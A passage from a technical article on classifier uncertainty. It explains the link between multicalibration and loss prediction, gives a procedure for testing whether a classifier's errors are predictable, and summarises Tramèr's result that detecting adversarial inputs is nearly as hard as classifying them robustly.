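| Smaller | 20% | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 0.346 |
| Everyone | 100% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.090 |

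The predictor is perfectly calibrated overall, and its estimate of its average loss is exactly right. But it estimates the same loss for everyone, while the real loss is about 13 times as high in the smaller group. A loss predictor that can distinguish the groups will estimate 0.026 for the larger group and 0.346 for the smaller one, which gives it an advantage of 0.016.

The predictor fails at *multicalibration*, which requires its probabilities to be right within each group and not just on average. To measure this, Gollakota and colleagues take a collection $C$ of weight functions with values between −1 and 1, and define the multicalibration error as

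$$\text{MCE}(C,p) = \max_{c \in C}\big|\,\mathbb{E}[(y-p)\,c]\,\big|$$

A function that is 1 for the smaller group and 0 for everyone else gives 0.2 × 0.32 = 0.064. Other functions can assign intermediate weights or depend on the network's features.

Their main theorem connects the two quantities. For a class $F$ of loss predictors, and weight functions derived from that class,

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\max_{F}\,\text{advantage} \;\leq\; \text{MCE}(C,p) \;\leq\; \sqrt{\max_{F'}\,\text{advantage}}$$

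where $F'$ also contains mixtures of the loss predictors with the predictor's own estimate. A second model can therefore have a large advantage only if multicalibration fails, and any such failure gives some loss predictor an advantage.

#### Why the theorem holds

For squared loss, the proof starts from an identity:

$$(y-p)^2 - p(1-p) = (y-p)(1-2p)$$

The left-hand side is the actual loss minus the predictor's own estimate of it. Let $\delta$ be the second model's estimate minus the predictor's own. Expanding the squared errors gives

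$$\text{advantage} = 2\,\mathbb{E}[\delta\,(1-2p)(y-p)] - \mathbb{E}[\delta^2]$$

If the advantage is positive, the first expectation is at least half of it. That expectation is the mean of the error $y-p$ multiplied by the weight function $\delta(1-2p)$, so the predictor violates multicalibration for this weight function by at least half the advantage.

To prove the other direction, suppose a weight function of this form exposes a failure of size $\beta$. Adding $\beta\delta$ to the predictor's own estimate gives an advantage of at least $2\beta^2 - \beta^2 = \beta^2$, which explains the square root. A failure of 0.1 may give an advantage of only 0.01, so it can be hard to detect in a small sample. In the treatment example, $\delta(1-2p)$ exposes a failure of 0.016, which is between the theorem's limits of 0.008 and 0.128.

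#### The blind spot at one half

The factor $1-2p$ is zero when $p = 1/2$. The squared loss is then 0.25 whichever label is correct, so the predictor's estimate of its own loss is exact even if its probability is badly wrong. A predictor that assigns 0.5 to everyone in the treatment example is far from calibrated, yet no loss predictor can improve on its own estimate. Gollakota and colleagues suggest testing several losses that miss different errors. Predicting whether the classifier's answer is wrong also avoids the problem, because a definite answer is either right or wrong even when the probability behind it is 1/2.

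#### Evidence from credit and marketing data

Gollakota and colleagues trained six kinds of predictor and four kinds of loss predictor on two tabular datasets, one about credit defaults and the other about bank marketing. They measured calibration in 13 groups of people for one dataset and 15 for the other. Loss predictors had a larger advantage when the worst group's calibration error was higher. Logistic regression, random forests and small neural networks were well calibrated overall and left the loss predictors almost nothing to predict, even within individual groups.

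The results agree with the theory, but they don't isolate its most interesting case, a predictor that is calibrated overall but wrong within groups, as in the treatment example. The predictors with the largest failures, such as naive Bayes, were badly calibrated overall. A loss predictor could gain much of its advantage by correcting that general error, without finding any group whose errors are missing from the overall figures. A stronger test would use predictors that are calibrated overall.

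### If errors are predictable, the predictor can improve

A multicalibration failure also shows how to improve the predictor. In the treatment example, changing the probabilities to 0.98 and 0.58 lowers the average squared loss from 0.090 to 0.064. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) notes that multicalibration over a rich collection of groups ensures a low loss, which calibration alone doesn't.

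The correction improves the probabilities but may not change any answers. Both 0.98 and 0.58 are above one half, so the corrected predictor still predicts that everyone will respond and is wrong for 10% of patients. But the correction does change how patients are ranked by confidence. Originally all patients had the same confidence, so confidence had an AUROC of 0.5 for detecting errors. The corrected probabilities raise this to 0.86, and a system that abstains on the smaller group will be wrong for 2% of the patients it accepts.

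With two labels, an answer should change only when its chance of error exceeds one half, since the other label is then more likely to be right. With more labels, knowing that an answer is probably wrong may not be enough to correct it. A second model might learn to flag "ship" as a probable error for the truck without a cabin and still fail to identify the truck.

This may be one reason MSP is hard to beat on familiar inputs. If a classifier has already learned most of what its features reveal about the label, a second model using the same features has little left to learn. Gollakota and colleagues apply the same reasoning to networks with an extra output that predicts the loss. At the end of training, either that output barely improves on the network's own estimate of its loss, or the main prediction could still be better. The extra output may still be useful during training, because it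 can show where the main prediction could be improved.

An auditor who has information that the classifier lacked may be able to find errors that would otherwise go undetected. Gollakota and colleagues give the example of a hospital that uses an X-ray classifier trained elsewhere. The hospital may also have patients' medical histories and doctors' observations, which could reveal errors that nobody could predict from the X-ray. Features from a large pretrained network can help in the same way, as can labelled patches from a hospital that contributed no training data. If the information is also available for new patients, developers can use it to improve the classifier as well as audit it.

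### Testing a classifier for predictable errors

Anyone with enough labelled data can test whether a classifier's errors are more predictable than its confidence suggests:

1. Collect labelled inputs that the classifier did not train on, from the source where it will be used. Split them into three parts.
2. Use one part to fit an increasing function that turns the classifier's confidence into a calibrated chance of error. Without this step, a second model could win merely by correcting general overconfidence, which wouldn't improve the ranking.
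3. Use another part to train a model that predicts whether each answer is wrong, from the confidence and the classifier's features. Boosted trees or a small neural network will do.
4. Compare the two estimates on the remaining part, by mean squared error and by AUROC. Resample the inputs to see how much the difference could vary by chance.
5. If the second model wins, look at the inputs that it considers much riskier than the confidence does. If they have something in common, they may form an error slice, which needs its own check on fresh data.
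6. If it doesn't win, try again with information that the classifier lacked, such as scanner details, patient records or features from another network.

If the second model does better using only the classifier's own features, developers can probably improve the probabilities without collecting a new kind of information. If it does better only when given scanner details, the classifier needs those details or more varied training images. If nothing helps, the remaining errors may come from Bayes noise or incorrect labels, and repeated labelling is the next thing to try.

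A negative result may also mean that there were too few errors to learn from, which is also a problem for ConfidNet. One can check for this by planting a weakness, for example by marking 30% of the answers on one scanner's images as wrong, whether or not they are, and repeating the test. If the second model misses the planted weakness, its failure to find a real one is only weak evidence that none exists.

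Rabanser and Papernot ran a similar test. They trained a ResNet-18 on 80% of the training images and used the other 20% to train a small network to predict the ResNet's errors from its features. On CIFAR-10, the second network's advantage hardly changed as training went on. On CIFAR-100, it grew considerably for MSP, with or without temperature scaling, but not for self-adaptive training or the ensemble. On photographs of car models, there was a large increase for every method except the ensemble.

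They interpret an advantage near zero as a sign of nearly perfect ranking, but their graphs show only the *change* in advantage since the first epoch. A classifier whose errors were predictable from the start would also show a change near zero. A large advantage doesn't prove that the ranking is bad either, for the reason given in the second step.

A small advantage does limit how bad the ranking can be. Let $A$ be the advantage of the best possible model for predicting whether answers are wrong. Then the ranking error at coverage $c$ satisfies

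$$\varepsilon_{\text{rank}}(c) \leq \sqrt{2A/c}$$

because confidence can misrank inputs only where it differs from the true chance of being right, and $A$ is the average square of that difference. (Rabanser and Papernot give the limit as $\sqrt{2A}$, but their proof loses the factor $1/c$ and relies on an equation that doesn't hold in general.) With $A = 0.001$ and 80% coverage, better ranking could raise accuracy on accepted inputs by at most 5 percentage points. In practice nobody knows $A$, and a particular second model gives only a minimum for it.

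### Deliberately altered inputs

All of this assumes that inputs come from a source that doesn't react to the classifier. If someone alters inputs to cause mistakes, average performance on a test set is no longer a reliable guide, because the altered inputs may be the very ones on which the classifier or its detector fails. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that noticing an altered input is, in one important sense, nearly as hard as classifying it correctly.

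Suppose an alteration can move an input by a distance of at most $\epsilon$, under any fixed measure of distance. A *robust classifier* correctly labels the original input and every altered version. A *robust detector* can also reject inputs. It must label the original correctly, and it must either label each altered version correctly or reject it. By the theorem, if a detector fails on a share $\beta$ of inputs at distance $\epsilon$, one can construct a classifier that fails on at most a share $\beta$ at distance $\epsilon/2$.

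The classifier uses the detector's label for any input the detector accepts. If the detector rejects an input, the classifier searches within distance $\epsilon/2$ of it for one that the detector accepts, and uses the detector's label for that one.

This works for any altered input $\hat{x}$ within $\epsilon/2$ of an original input $x$ on which the detector is robust. The search around $\hat{x}$ can always find an accepted input, because $x$ itself is close enough and the detector accepts it. Any input found this way is within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ and therefore within $\epsilon$ of $x$. The detector never gives a wrong label at that distance from $x$, so the classifier's answer is correct. Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

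Conversely, given a classifier that is robust at distance $\epsilon/2$, one can build a detector that is robust at distance $\epsilon$ by rejecting any input within $\epsilon/2$ of one that the classifier labels differently. This detector may reject more unaltered inputs, so its accuracy on them can be lower than the classifier's.

The theorem's main limitation is that turning a detector into a classifier requires searching every input within a given distance, which is usually infeasible for a neural network. A robust detector could therefore still be much easier to run than a robust classifier, and proofs that robust classification requires too much computation don't automatically apply to detection.

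The construction needs no additional training data, however, so results about how much data robust classification requires also apply to detection at twice the distance. Tramèr argues that this matters because the evidence suggests that data limits robustness more than computing power does. If a detector appears to handle 90% of inputs at distance 8, its developers should ask whether they would believe that a classifier trained on the same data handles 90% at distance 4. If they wouldn't, they have good reason to suspect that their tests missed the most damaging alterations.
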